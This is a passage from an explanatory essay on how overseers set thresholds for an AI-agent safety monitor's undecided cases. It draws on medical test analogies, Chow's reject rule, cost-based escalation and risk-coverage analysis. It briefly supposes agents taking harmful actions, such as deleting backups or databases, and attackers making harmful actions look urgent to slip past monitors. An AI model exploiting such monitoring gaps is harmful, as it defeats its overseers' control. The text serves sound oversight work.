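In *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone* (2025), 961 of 4,413 patients fell into the group, and further tests showed that 7.2% of them had had a heart attack. In *An Algorithmic Approach Is Superior to the 99th Percentile Upper Reference Limits*, which used a slightly longer gap between measurements, the figure was 10.2% of 176 patients. For comparison, *Diagnostic validation of a novel high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay* (2026) found heart attacks in 0.5% of the patients ruled out and in 56% to 63% of those ruled in, depending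 on the criterion. The last column below comes from the pooled analysis.

| Group | Heart attack at this visit | Death or major cardiac event within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Observe | 7% to 10% | 8.1% |
| Ruled in | 56% to 63% | 10% |

At the first visit, the observe group has far fewer heart attacks than the ruled-in group, but a year later the two groups have fared almost equally badly. A likely reason is that an intermediate troponin level often comes from another illness, such as heart failure or an abnormal heart rhythm. In the 2025 cohort, 5.1% of the observe group died within a year, and those who died were older and had more heart and circulatory disease than the survivors.

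Failed prenatal tests were also linked to worse outcomes. Among women whose pregnancies had no chromosomal disorder, 4.6% of those whose first test failed gave birth before 34 weeks, compared with 1.5% of those who got a result. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, affected 9.4% of the first group and 3.9% of the second.

An overseer who investigates undecided cases should therefore look for harm of any kind, including kinds the monitor's builders did not have in mind. The timing of the investigation also matters, because some harm appears late. At 30 days, only 0.7% of the observe group had died or had a major cardiac event, and a study that stopped there would have made them look safe. Similarly, an agent that deletes a backup may cause no visible damage until someone needs the backup.

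### When a second test helps

In SMART, 427 of the 602 women without a result gave a second blood sample, and 315 of them (74%) then got a result. Across the studies in the 2016 accuracy review, 86% of 5,789 repeat tests succeeded. A retry therefore often produces a result, but its value depends on why the first test failed. Stahlmann and colleagues note that doctors can usually repeat a test if the reason for the failure is clearly unrelated to the condition. If the reason is related, the failure is evidence about the condition.

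Many undecided results are due to chance. He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of retest reliability for pregnant women undergoing cfDNA testing*, attributed 98 of 111 missing results at their hospital to fluctuations in the data. *Cell-Free Fetal DNA for Prenatal Screening of Aneuploidies and Autosomal Trisomies* describes a study in which the laboratory ran the same samples again and got a result for 94% of them. The pregnancies had not changed, so the first failures cannot have been strong evidence about them.

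Repeating the test can also work because the case changes. In *Performance of cell-free DNA sequencing-based non-invasive prenatal testing*, 1,163 women had a fetal fraction below the 4% that Italian rules required. All eventually got a result from a later sample, because the amount of fetal DNA in the blood rises as pregnancy advances. *The feasibility of the 1-h high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T algorithm* (Ruangsomboon, Mekavuthikul and colleagues, 2018) describes how doctors test the observe group again at three hours, because troponin also changes with time. A monitor can likewise retry after the user has answered a question or the agent has listed the files it plans to delete.

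Repeating the test is much less useful when the cause is a lasting feature of the case. *Fetal Y chromosome abnormalities cause false-low fetal fraction in NIPT* (2026) gives an example, since these abnormalities can themselves make the fetal fraction look too low. Of 24,101 women, 214 had a low reading, and 193 of these took the test again. The second test worked for 144 of them, putting 143 at low risk and one at high risk, which turned out to be a false alarm. Of the remaining 70 women, 49 had a second low reading and 21 had no second test. Diagnostic testing confirmed chromosomal abnormalities in 10 of these 70 pregnancies, or 14%.

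Retries can sort a monitor's undecided cases in the same way. Suppose the overseer reruns the monitor on all 440, and it correctly decides 300 of the harmless actions but only one of the harmful ones. Five of the remaining 139 actions are harmful, so the risk among them is 3.6%, compared with 1.4% among the original 440. An overseer who uses one risk estimate for all undecided cases, regardless of how often the monitor has retried them, would underestimate the risk of those that stay undecided after a retry.

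The evidence is mixed on whether persistent failures are riskier. In SMART, the trisomy rate was 1.7% after one failed test and 1.8% after two, but the second figure is based on only two cases out of 112. In *Genome-Wide Cell-Free DNA Test for Fetal Chromosomal Abnormalities and Variants*, 5 of the 64 women who got a result from a second sample were at high risk, while the pregnancies that never got a result all ended normally.

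A successful retry can also be wrong. In the SMART study, 315 pregnancies had a result from a second sample. Two of them had a trisomy, about the same rate as among women whose first test had worked. The second test detected one and classified the other, a case of trisomy 18, as low risk.

When the cause of an undecided result persists, the doctor needs a test that the same cause does not affect. Amniocentesis still works when the fetal fraction is low. For patients in the observe group, doctors may use a heart scan, an X-ray of the coronary arteries or further recordings of the heart's rhythm. For an agent's action, asking the user or doing a trial run of the command can serve the same purpose.

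Medical bodies have disagreed about when to stop repeating a test. In 2016 the American College of Medical Genetics advised offering a diagnostic test instead of taking a second blood sample if the fetal fraction was low at a stage when it should have been adequate (Medical Xpress, 2016). SMFM's 2025 leaflet lists a repeat, a different blood test and a diagnostic test as options. One argument against repeating is the delay. In the 2026 study of low readings, the second sample came an average of three weeks after the first.

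A laboratory can also look more closely at the first failure before deciding. *Combining the use of a fetal fraction‐based risk algorithm* describes a score based on how far a woman's fetal fraction differs from the level expected for her weight and stage of pregnancy. A low fraction is less surprising in a heavy woman than in a light one. An overseer could likewise check whether the monitor usually fails to decide on actions of this type, or whether this case is unusual.

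### Measuring the risk of one's own undecided cases

These medical ratios run from about 2 to 6, and no one can tell in advance where a particular monitor will fall. The overseer has to measure the monitor's ratio by drawing a random sample of undecided cases and investigating each one until it is clear whether the action was harmful. That may mean reading the whole session, running the action on a copy of the system or asking the user what they wanted. If the system blocks undecided actions, the investigator has to work out what an action would have done, which is harder than looking at what it did.

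The sample must be random because cases that someone has already followed up are rarely typical. In SMART, 4 of the 427 women who gave a second sample had a pregnancy with a trisomy (0.9%), compared with 6 of the 175 who gave no second sample (3.4%). Anyone who had studied only the women who gave a second sample would have put the risk at about half its true value of 1.7%. For a monitor, studying only the cases that users complained about would probably make the risk look too high, while studying only those that were quick to check might make it look too low.

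The investigators should not know the monitor's verdict. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that experts who know a test's result can let it influence their diagnosis, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. The overseer can guard against this by mixing some cleared and flagged actions into the sample and removing the verdicts. Some cases will remain unclear even after a full investigation, and the overseer should count them separately. If a sample of 50 contains one harmful action and three that nobody can settle, the estimated share of harmful actions is between 2% and 8%.

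Small samples are the main difficulty. A sample of 50 from the example's 440 undecided actions has a 48% chance of containing none of the 6 harmful ones, a 38% chance of containing exactly one, and a 14% chance of containing more. The overseer would therefore estimate the risk at 0%, 2%, or at least 4%, when the true figure is 1.4%.

Finding no harmful actions in 50 cases is weak evidence of safety. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so finding none in 50 cases is compatible with a risk of up to 6%. If the true risk is 1.4%, the overseer needs about 220 cases, drawn over several days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action.

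Reviewing 50 cases a day for 20 days would cover 1,000 cases, of which about 14 would be harmful. The 95% confidence interval for the harmful share would run from about 0.8% to 2.3%, enough to show that undecided actions are riskier than the average of 0.2%. At half an hour per case, the review would take 500 hours.

Estimating the likelihood ratio takes more information, because the overseer also needs the base rate of harmful actions, including those the monitor cleared. In the example, the monitor cleared 9,500 actions, 2 of them harmful, and a random sample of 1,000 cleared actions would miss both about 80% of the time. The overseer can choose a response to undecided cases without this ratio, using only their risk and how bad each possible mistake would be.

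Separate estimates for each cause of indecision would be more useful than one overall figure, but they need even more data. Norton and colleagues split SMART's 602 failures into three groups by fetal fraction (low, adequate or not reported). The trisomy rates were 2.1% (four cases), 1.0% (two cases) and 1.9% (four cases), and these counts are too small to show whether the rates really differ.

An overseer can learn more from the same effort by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 40 of the 440 undecided actions affect live systems. The overseer could investigate all 40, plus a random 40 of the other 400, and count each harmful action in that random sample as ten. This would give a complete count for live systems that day, but only a rough estimate for the rest.

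Any such estimate applies only to one version of the monitor and one pattern of use. An updated algorithm for the SMART test cut the share of women without a first result from 3.4% to 1.4%, and an improved monitor would likewise leave a different set of cases undecided. The overseer should sample again after each update and when there is reason to think someone is causing indecision on purpose.

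## Choosing a response by its expected cost

An overseer who knows that 1.4% of undecided actions are harmful still has to decide how to handle the undecided actions. The best response depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and engineers have had a rule for weighing such mistakes since the 1950s.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters from cheques and other business documents. When poor printing made a character ambiguous, the machine could reject it and leave it for a second scan or a human inspector. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on when to reject.

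In the simplest version, every wrong answer costs the same and declining has a fixed price. Let an error cost 1 and declining cost *t*. If the most probable answer has a probability of 0.85, giving it has an expected cost of 0.15, so the machine should answer if *t* is above 0.15 and decline if *t* is below it. In general, it should decline whenever

1 − (probability of the best answer) > *t*

Suppose a monitor has two possible answers, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for declining. It would decline whenever the probability of harm was between 10% and 90%. If the penalty for declining were above 0.5, it would never decline, because choosing between the two answers at random has an expected cost of 0.5.

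Choosing the response with the lowest expected cost in each case gives the lowest expected total cost that any rule using the same information can achieve. The total is the sum of the costs of the individual decisions, and the decision on one case doesn't change the cost of another.

Chow also proved that his rule makes the fewest errors of any rule that declines the same share of cases, regardless of how bad an error is compared with declining. A different rule that declines the same share must answer some case that Chow's rule declines, and decline one that Chow's rule answers. The case it answers is at least as likely to go wrong as the one it declines, so the swap cannot reduce errors.

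The 1970 paper adds that at a threshold of *t*, declining one more case removes *t* errors on average. When there are two possible answers, the monitor has an even chance of being wrong on the most doubtful cases, so declining two of them removes about one error. At a threshold of 0.1, removing one error takes about ten declined cases. An overseer who keeps widening a monitor's "unsure" band lowers the threshold, so each extra declined case removes fewer errors.

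Researchers still treat Chow's rule as the standard. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses it to define optimal rejection and shows that a method based on density ratios can reproduce it. But all of these results assume calibrated probabilities.

### Three responses, three costs

Errors are seldom equally harmful. In Chow's example, reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. In the 1957 paper, Chow therefore assigns a cost to each combination of truth and decision, and picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. The cost of declining to decide can also depend on the truth, which matters for a monitor because the reviewer who takes over an undecided case can get it wrong too.

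Let *p* be the probability that an undecided action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, *B* the loss if a harmless one is blocked, and *R* the loss from the review itself. The reviewer misses a share *m* of harmful actions and wrongly stops a share *f* of harmless ones.

| Response | Cost if the action is harmful | Cost if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | *L* | 0 |
| Block | 0 | *B* |
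| Escalate | *R* + *mL* | *R* + *fB* |

Weighting the two columns by *p* and 1 − *p* gives the expected costs:

proceed: *pL*

block: (1 − *p*)*B*

escalate: *R* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

Without a reviewer, the overseer should block when (1 − *p*)*B* is less than *pL*, which happens when *p* is above *B*/(*B* + *L*). A reviewer splits this single threshold into two. Escalating is cheaper than proceeding when *R* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fB* is less than *pL*. Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives

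*p* > (*R* + *fB*) / ((1 − *m*)*L* + *fB*)

Escalating is cheaper than blocking when the same sum is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, which gives

*p* < ((1 − *f*)*B* − *R*) / ((1 − *f*)*B* + *mL*)

The overseer lets an action run if its risk is below the lower threshold, blocks it if the risk is above the upper one, and escalates it if the risk falls between them. If the lower threshold comes out above the upper one, escalating is never the best choice. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives a general pair of thresholds for unequal costs and includes the same condition for when rejection, its equivalent of escalation, is never optimal.

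### The running example

Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000, blocking a harmless one costs $20 in lost time, and a review costs $5. The reviewer wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions. The risk is 6 in 440, or 1.36%.

Letting an undecided action run then costs about 136 on average, and blocking it costs just under 20. Escalating costs about 12 if the reviewer misses 5% of harmful actions. Of this, 5 comes from the review itself, 6.8 from the harmful actions that the reviewer misses, and 0.4 from the harmless ones that the reviewer stops. At the 86.4% miss rate that one study measured for paid testers, escalating costs 123. That is only slightly less than letting the action run, and six times the cost of blocking it.

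| Reviewer's miss rate | Cost of escalating at a risk of 1.36% | Escalating is cheapest at risks of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.05% to 74% |
| 5% | 12 | 0.06% to 2.8% |
| 10% | 19 | 0.06% to 1.4% |
| 30% | 46 | 0.08% to 0.5% |
| 86.4% | 123 | never |

The reviewer's mistakes hardly affect the lower threshold, but the upper one falls from 74% to 2.8% when the miss rate rises from 0% to 5%. When harm is so much worse than blocking, a small chance of missing a harmful action soon outweighs the benefit of clearing harmless ones.

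Escalating has a lower expected cost than blocking only if 136*m* + 5.4 is below 19.7, so *m*, the share of harmful actions the reviewer misses, must be below about 10.5%. A reviewer who caught all of 27 planted harmful actions would just meet the usual 95% standard of evidence for this, but a reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all 27 only one time in four.

If the reviewer misses 5% of harmful actions, the thresholds also support how the example's overseer handles the other actions. Cleared actions have a 0.02% risk of being harmful and should run. Flagged actions have a 20% risk and should be blocked, even though four in five are harmless, because the expected cost per action is 16 for blocking and 105 for escalating.

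The 440 undecided actions in a day have an expected cost of 60,000 if they all run, 8,680 if the system blocks them, and about 5,370 if they go to the better reviewer. Escalation therefore saves about 3,300 a day compared with blocking, and either option saves more than 50,000 compared with letting them all run. An overseer who is unsure of the reviewer's quality risks far less by blocking too much than by letting everything through.

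The cost of a review, *R*, can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of Chow's rule with a separate cost for each input, and an overseer can do the same. If checking one action means reading a four-hour session, *R* may be well above 5. At the risk and miss rate used here, escalating is no longer worthwhile once *R* exceeds about 12.50.

### The same thresholds in medicine

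Doctors face this choice when a patient may have a disease and a further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test and act on the result if it is between them.

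Treating a patient corresponds to blocking an action, since both prevent the feared harm but do some damage when they weren't needed. Testing corresponds to escalating. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the formulas in terms of the benefit of treating a sick patient, the loss from treating a healthy one, the test's accuracy and the test's own cost. Replacing these with *L*, *B*, the reviewer's error rates and *R* gives the thresholds above.

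Böttcher and Felder also show that a test is most valuable at the probability where the doctor would otherwise be indifferent between treating and not treating. For the overseer, that probability is *B*/(*B* + *L*), or 0.2% in the example. Proceeding and blocking both cost about 20 there, and a review reduces this cost by a fraction 1 − *m* − *f*. If that saving is less than the cost of the review, escalating isn't worthwhile at any level of risk. A review that costs 5 saves 18.6 with the reviewer who misses 5% but only 2.3 with the one who misses 86.4%, so no undecided action in the example should go to the second reviewer at that cost.

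The medical literature also shows how hard it is to estimate the costs. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which a doctor should start treatment if no further test is available. Basinga and colleagues asked 28 health professionals in Rwanda for this threshold, and their intuitive answers averaged 52.5%. The threshold calculated from published death and illness rates was 2.7%. In a study of 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the intuitive threshold was 25% and the calculated one was 5.9%.

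Each threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two mistakes. Since the threshold is *B*/(*B* + *L*), dividing 1 minus the threshold by the threshold gives *L*/*B*. A threshold of 2.7% means that leaving a sick patient untreated is about 36 times as bad as treating a healthy one. A threshold of 52.5% means that the two mistakes are about equally bad, and few doctors would agree with that for a disease that often kills.

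One explanation, from de Rooij and colleagues, is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. When Basinga and colleagues added regret and money to the calculation, the threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the intuitive figure. De Rooij and colleagues also note that the formula leaves out pressures such as overloaded clinics, so the intuitive figure isn't necessarily wrong.

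An overseer can use the same conversion to check the costs set for an agent. Someone who would block an action only once the risk of harm reaches 5% is treating a harmful action as 19 times as bad as a needless block. If they have also set *L* at 10,000 and *B* at 20, a ratio of 500, they need to reconsider either the 5% threshold or the estimates. Perhaps *B* should be higher than 20, because users who meet many needless blocks switch the monitor off.

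The harm from a mistake can also differ greatly between cases that look alike. De Rooij and colleagues report a study in which Boyles and colleagues gave doctors short descriptions of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, then inferred the thresholds from the doctors' choices. For a stable hospital patient, a common rapid test was worth doing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range for the same test was 0.08% to 23%, because a missed diagnosis would do much more damage. An agent's actions also differ in how much harm a mistake would do, so a single pair of thresholds would fit them poorly.

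### When the probability is uncertain

The calculation so far has treated 1.36% as known, but in practice it is estimated from a sample. Uncertainty about *p* does not by itself change the best response. Each cost is a straight line in *p*, so its average over several possible values of *p* equals the cost at their average. An overseer who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2.6% should respond as if it were 1.35%. The uncertainty matters only because reducing it before settling on a policy may be worth the effort.

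A rough probability estimate is often enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only whether a probability is above or below the threshold. If the cost of declining is 0.2, a classifier can give an answer whose probability is known to be above 0.8, whether the exact figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

In the example, a review of 1,000 undecided cases would put the risk between about 0.8% and 2.3%. If the reviewer misses 5%, escalating has the lowest expected cost across that whole interval, so further sampling would not change the decision. If the reviewer misses 10%, the upper threshold of 1.4% falls inside the interval, and the overseer would be unsure whether to escalate or block. The two options have almost the same expected cost near that threshold, so a wrong choice there would make little difference.

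Showing that undecided actions are safe enough to run would take much more data. Their risk would have to be below 0.06%, and to be 95% confident of that, an overseer would need to investigate about 5,300 of them and find none harmful.

Systematic errors in *p* are more dangerous than sampling error, and they can arise when the overseer takes *p* directly from the monitor's score. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a monitor, this would mean adjusting the lower and upper thresholds separately on labelled cases instead of computing both from the costs.

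An error rate predicted from a monitor's own probabilities doesn't reveal whether those probabilities are wrong. Under Chow's rule, one can predict a classifier's error rate from its stated probabilities without checking any answers. Fukunaga and Kessell tested this on simulated data in a 1972 paper. When they had to estimate the classifier's parameters from a limited sample, the predicted error rate was far below the real one. An overseer who trusts the monitor's probabilities in the cost formulas could also underestimate its errors, and would then let too many actions run.

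An average risk can also hide groups that need different responses. Suppose 40 of the 440 undecided actions affect live systems, including three of the six harmful ones. Their risk is 7.5%, so the overseer should block them. The other 400 have a risk of 0.75%, so the overseer should send them to the reviewer. This policy has an expected cost of about 4,400 a day, compared with 5,370 for escalating everything.

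Retrying the monitor also creates groups of this kind. In the earlier retry example, the 139 actions still undecided after a second run have a risk of 3.6%. That is above the upper threshold of 2.8%, so blocking has a lower expected cost than escalating, at about 19 per action compared with 23. The best response to an "undecided" result can therefore change from a review after one attempt to a block after two.

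### Losses that cannot be undone

The choice to escalate in the example also depends on *L*. With the other numbers fixed, escalating has the lowest expected cost when *L* is between about 420 and 21,000. The overseer does not need an exact figure, but should not use the same *L* for a file that can be restored from a backup as for the only copy of a customer database.

Suppose that deleting the database would cost 10 million. If the monitor clears the deletion, a 0.02% risk remains, so running it costs about 2,100 on average. Escalating costs about 110 and blocking costs 20, so an action like this should not run even when the monitor clears it. If the deletion is an essential part of the task, blocking it costs more than 20. If blocking costs 2,000, escalating becomes the cheapest response, at about 150.

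The overseer can use the same reasoning to decide when an agent should ask the user. Chen and colleagues contrast a health records system, which needs confirmation for nearly every change, with a personal scratchpad, where routine edits can go ahead. They leave the operator to find the right threshold for each service by trial and tuning, but the operator can calculate a starting value from the costs of the two errors. If a missed question costs *k* times as much as a needless one, and *q* is the probability that an action needs no confirmation, the agent should proceed without asking only if *q* is at least *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 9, the threshold is 0.9. This only works if *q* is calibrated, so the operator would still need labelled cases from the service to check it.

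A more basic limitation is that expected cost doesn't account for whether an organisation could survive a single very large loss. With a reviewer who misses 5%, a harmful undecided action gets through about once every three days. A company that loses 10,000 each time can absorb this and still come out ahead over a year, but if one loss could end the business, there would be no later savings to make up for it. In an expected-cost calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10 million is equal to a certain loss of 10,000, and many organisations would not treat the two as equal. They can set *L* higher than the direct damage, or leave actions that risk very large losses out of the calculation and never let them run on a monitor's approval alone.

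*B* should also reflect that a block can be temporary. Blocking a deletion that may be impossible to undo still leaves the option of running it tomorrow. If the user will probably answer a question within an hour, *B* should include an hour's delay, not the whole value of the task. An overseer who counts every block as a permanent refusal will overestimate *B* and let too many irreversible actions through.

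### When waiting does harm

Some actions are worth little, or become harmful, if they come late. For example, an agent may be about to revoke a leaked password or undo a faulty software release that is losing orders. Blocking such an action is no longer the safe choice, because the harm continues during the delay.

Doctors adjust for urgency in the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can be lethal and needs quick treatment. But they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that the treatment threshold changes as the patient's condition improves or deteriorates.

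To include delay in the formulas, let *D* be the cost of holding up a harmless action while someone reviews it. Escalating then costs

*R* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)(*fB* + *D*)

Suppose the monitor cannot decide on an action that would undo a faulty release, and that blocking the action when it is harmless would cost 5,000 dollars instead of 20. At the same risk of 1.36%, blocking it costs about 4,930 and letting it run costs 136. Escalating costs 110 plus almost all of *D*, the cost of the delay, so it is the best response only if the delay costs less than about 26. If the fault is losing 10 dollars a minute, the reviewer must answer in less than three minutes. If the review would take longer, letting the action run is cheaper.

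An action in a queue can be worth escalating when it arrives but not worth holding twenty minutes later, so the overseer should decide in advance what happens when time runs out. It may be best to let an urgent repair with a limited *L* run, but the overseer should usually still block a large payment and tell the user at once. The overseer must also estimate *p* specifically for urgent actions, because someone trying to get a harmful action past the monitor has every reason to make it look urgent, and *p* may then be much higher than 1.36%.

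### Running the action in a reversible form

Besides proceeding, blocking or escalating, another option is for the agent to take a step that the user can undo if it turns out to be wrong. The agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or copy a database before changing it. This lets the task continue.

Let *S* be the cost of making an action reversible, and *r* the share of the loss that remains if the action is harmful. The expected cost of this response is

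*S* + *prL*

If *S* is 2 and *r* is 5%, the cost in the example is about 9, compared with 12 for escalating to the better reviewer. But escalating has a lower cost if *r* is above about 7.5%, and so does blocking if *r* is above 13%. A safeguard that removes only half the loss has a cost of 70 per action, which is far worse than blocking.

The remaining share *r* depends on whether a backup exists, whether someone notices the damage before the backup expires, and whether restoring it works. If nobody ever looks, *r* is close to 1 however good the backup is. A backup also cannot reverse every harm. It can bring back deleted records, but it cannot make a leaked password secret again or recall a sent email. For such actions, the reversible form has to stop before the harmful step, as when an email is saved as a draft, and the overseer still has to decide whether to send it.

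A reversible run combines well with a later review when time is short. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of harmful actions and can undo 98% of the damage from those, leaving about 7% of the loss. Adding the costs of the copy, the review and the occasional needless reversal brings the total to about 17, compared with 12 for a review beforehand. Because the agent does not have to wait, the later review is worthwhile whenever delaying a harmless action would cost more than the extra 5.

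## Limiting risk when the costs are not known

The thresholds in the previous section depend on the costs of a harmful action, a needless block and a review, and an overseer may have no credible figures for these. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where the cost of a handover is hard to estimate. The overseer can instead set a limit either on how often the monitor's decisions may be wrong or on how many cases it may leave undecided.

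### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases the monitor decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Both depend on how confident the monitor must be before its verdict counts. Suppose a monitor has judged ten test actions, and investigators have established which verdicts were right. The table lists the verdicts from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the overseer accepts that verdict and all those above it.

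| Confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence scores were random, selective risk would stay around 30% at any coverage. With useful scores, it falls as the overseer accepts fewer verdicts. Here it falls to 14% at 70% coverage but climbs to 33% at 30% coverage, because one of the three most confident verdicts is wrong. A rise at low coverage is a sign of confident errors, though with ten cases it could easily be chance.

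If the scores ranked the verdicts perfectly, the seven right ones would come first. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ideal ranking as a benchmark. If a monitor is right on a share *a* of all cases, the lowest possible selective risk at coverage *c* is zero when *c* is at most *a*, and 1 − *a*/*c* when *c* is larger. Here *a* is 70%, so the lowest possible risk at 80% coverage is 12.5%, half of the 25% in the table.

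The same reasoning shows how many cases a monitor must leave undecided. If its error rate on all cases is *μ* and the limit is a lower figure *α*, the undecided share must be at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

To meet a 10% limit, the monitor in the table must leave at least 22% of cases undecided. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) recommends calculating this minimum as a first check, since no choice of threshold can lower it. One large model had an average error of 24% when extracting names from text, so it had to leave at least 15.6% of cases undecided to meet a 10% limit.

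Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real and ideal curves to five causes. Some cases cannot be settled from the input, as with a vague instruction to an agent. The model may also be too weak for cases that a better one would get right, or its scores may rank cases in the wrong order. A small test set makes the measured curve unreliable. The fifth cause is imperfect training, together with inputs unlike the training data.

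In their image experiments, rescaling the confidence scores improved calibration but hardly narrowed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most. Terven and colleagues similarly found that rescaling did not change the AUC. An overseer who wants fewer errors at the same coverage therefore needs a stronger monitor or a better source of confidence scores.

### Comparing whole curves

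Researchers often reduce a curve to one number, the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives too much weight to confident errors. In a list of ten verdicts ordered from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 100% to the selective risk when only one verdict is covered, 50% when two are covered, 33% when three are covered, and so on. An error in last place adds only 10%, and only when all ten are covered. The first error therefore counts 29 times as much as the last.

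Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, not just the accepted ones. An error in first place then adds 10% in each of the ten rows, and counts ten times as much as one in last place. When they ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, this change altered the top three on five of the datasets. In one comparison, the usual area favoured a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors, because the better method made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Test sets for monitors also contain disputed labels, and a few of these could decide such a comparison.

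Either area also averages over thresholds that no overseer would use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse a request, optimizing it for low false-alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%. The test was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse. Still, an overseer who knows roughly what coverage or false-alarm rate the system can tolerate should compare monitors at that level.

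### A limit on coverage or on risk

An overseer with a fixed number of reviewers has to keep coverage at or above some minimum, and wants the lowest selective risk possible within that limit. If the reviewers can take at most four of the ten cases in the table, coverage must be at least 60%. The best threshold is then 0.80, which has a selective risk of 14% and uses three of the four reviews. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this approach when nobody can put a number on the loss from declining a case but people can process declined cases only at a limited rate.

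The reverse problem is to find the highest coverage at a permitted risk. If the overseer permits a selective risk of 20%, the best threshold in the table is again 0.80, because accepting any more verdicts raises the risk above 20%.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that these two problems and Chow's cost model have the same kind of solution. The monitor picks the verdict with the lowest expected loss, and that loss is the case's risk. It gives the verdict if the risk is below a threshold and declines if it is above. If the risk is exactly at the threshold, the monitor may need to choose at random, which matters only when many cases have the same risk. The swapping argument for Chow's rule also applies to the other two problems.

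The three approaches differ only in the threshold. In the cost model, the threshold equals the cost of declining. When a minimum coverage is required, the overseer raises the threshold until the monitor decides enough cases. When a maximum risk is set instead, the overseer raises the threshold until the average risk of the decided cases reaches that limit.

An overseer who sets a limit is therefore still weighing declined cases against errors, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the review team is full, and the least doubtful case it receives has a 4% chance of a wrong verdict. The overseer is in effect treating a review as one twenty-fifth as bad as an error. If that ratio seems far too high or too low, the team is the wrong size.

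A limit on average risk also allows individual cases whose risk is well above it. Suppose 900 cases have a 0.5% risk each and the limit is 1%. The monitor could then decide another 112 cases with a 5% risk each and still meet the limit. As the number of trivial actions an agent takes grows, so does the number of risky ones that fit under the same average.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The theory assumes that the overseer knows each case's true risk. In practice the overseer has only a score and a sample of labelled cases. A threshold can look safe on that sample by chance, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure accounts for this.

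Suppose an overseer has 1,000 labelled cases that played no part in training the monitor. The selective risk should be below 2%, and the overseer accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The overseer sorts the cases by confidence and first tries a threshold in the middle, which accepts the 500 most confident verdicts. Say two of these are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.4%, but the true rate could be higher. With *k* errors among *n* accepted cases, an upper bound on the true rate is the value of *b* that solves

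Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = *δ*′

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true rate is *b*, and *δ*′ is the permitted chance of being misled. Each threshold the overseer tries is another opportunity for a lucky sample, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide the total permitted chance by the number of attempts. Ten attempts are enough for 1,000 cases, because each one halves the remaining range. *δ*′ is then 0.5% and *b* is about 1.8%.

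This is below 2%, so the overseer next tries a lower threshold that accepts 750 cases. If nine of those are wrong, *b* is about 2.6%, which is too high, so the overseer tries a higher threshold that accepts 625. After ten attempts, the overseer has narrowed the search to one threshold and its bound.

Later work uses the same idea but searches for thresholds differently. Kotte and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) test thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive and stop at the first failure, which lets them use the full permitted chance of error in every test. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar bound to verdicts by language models that judge other models' work.

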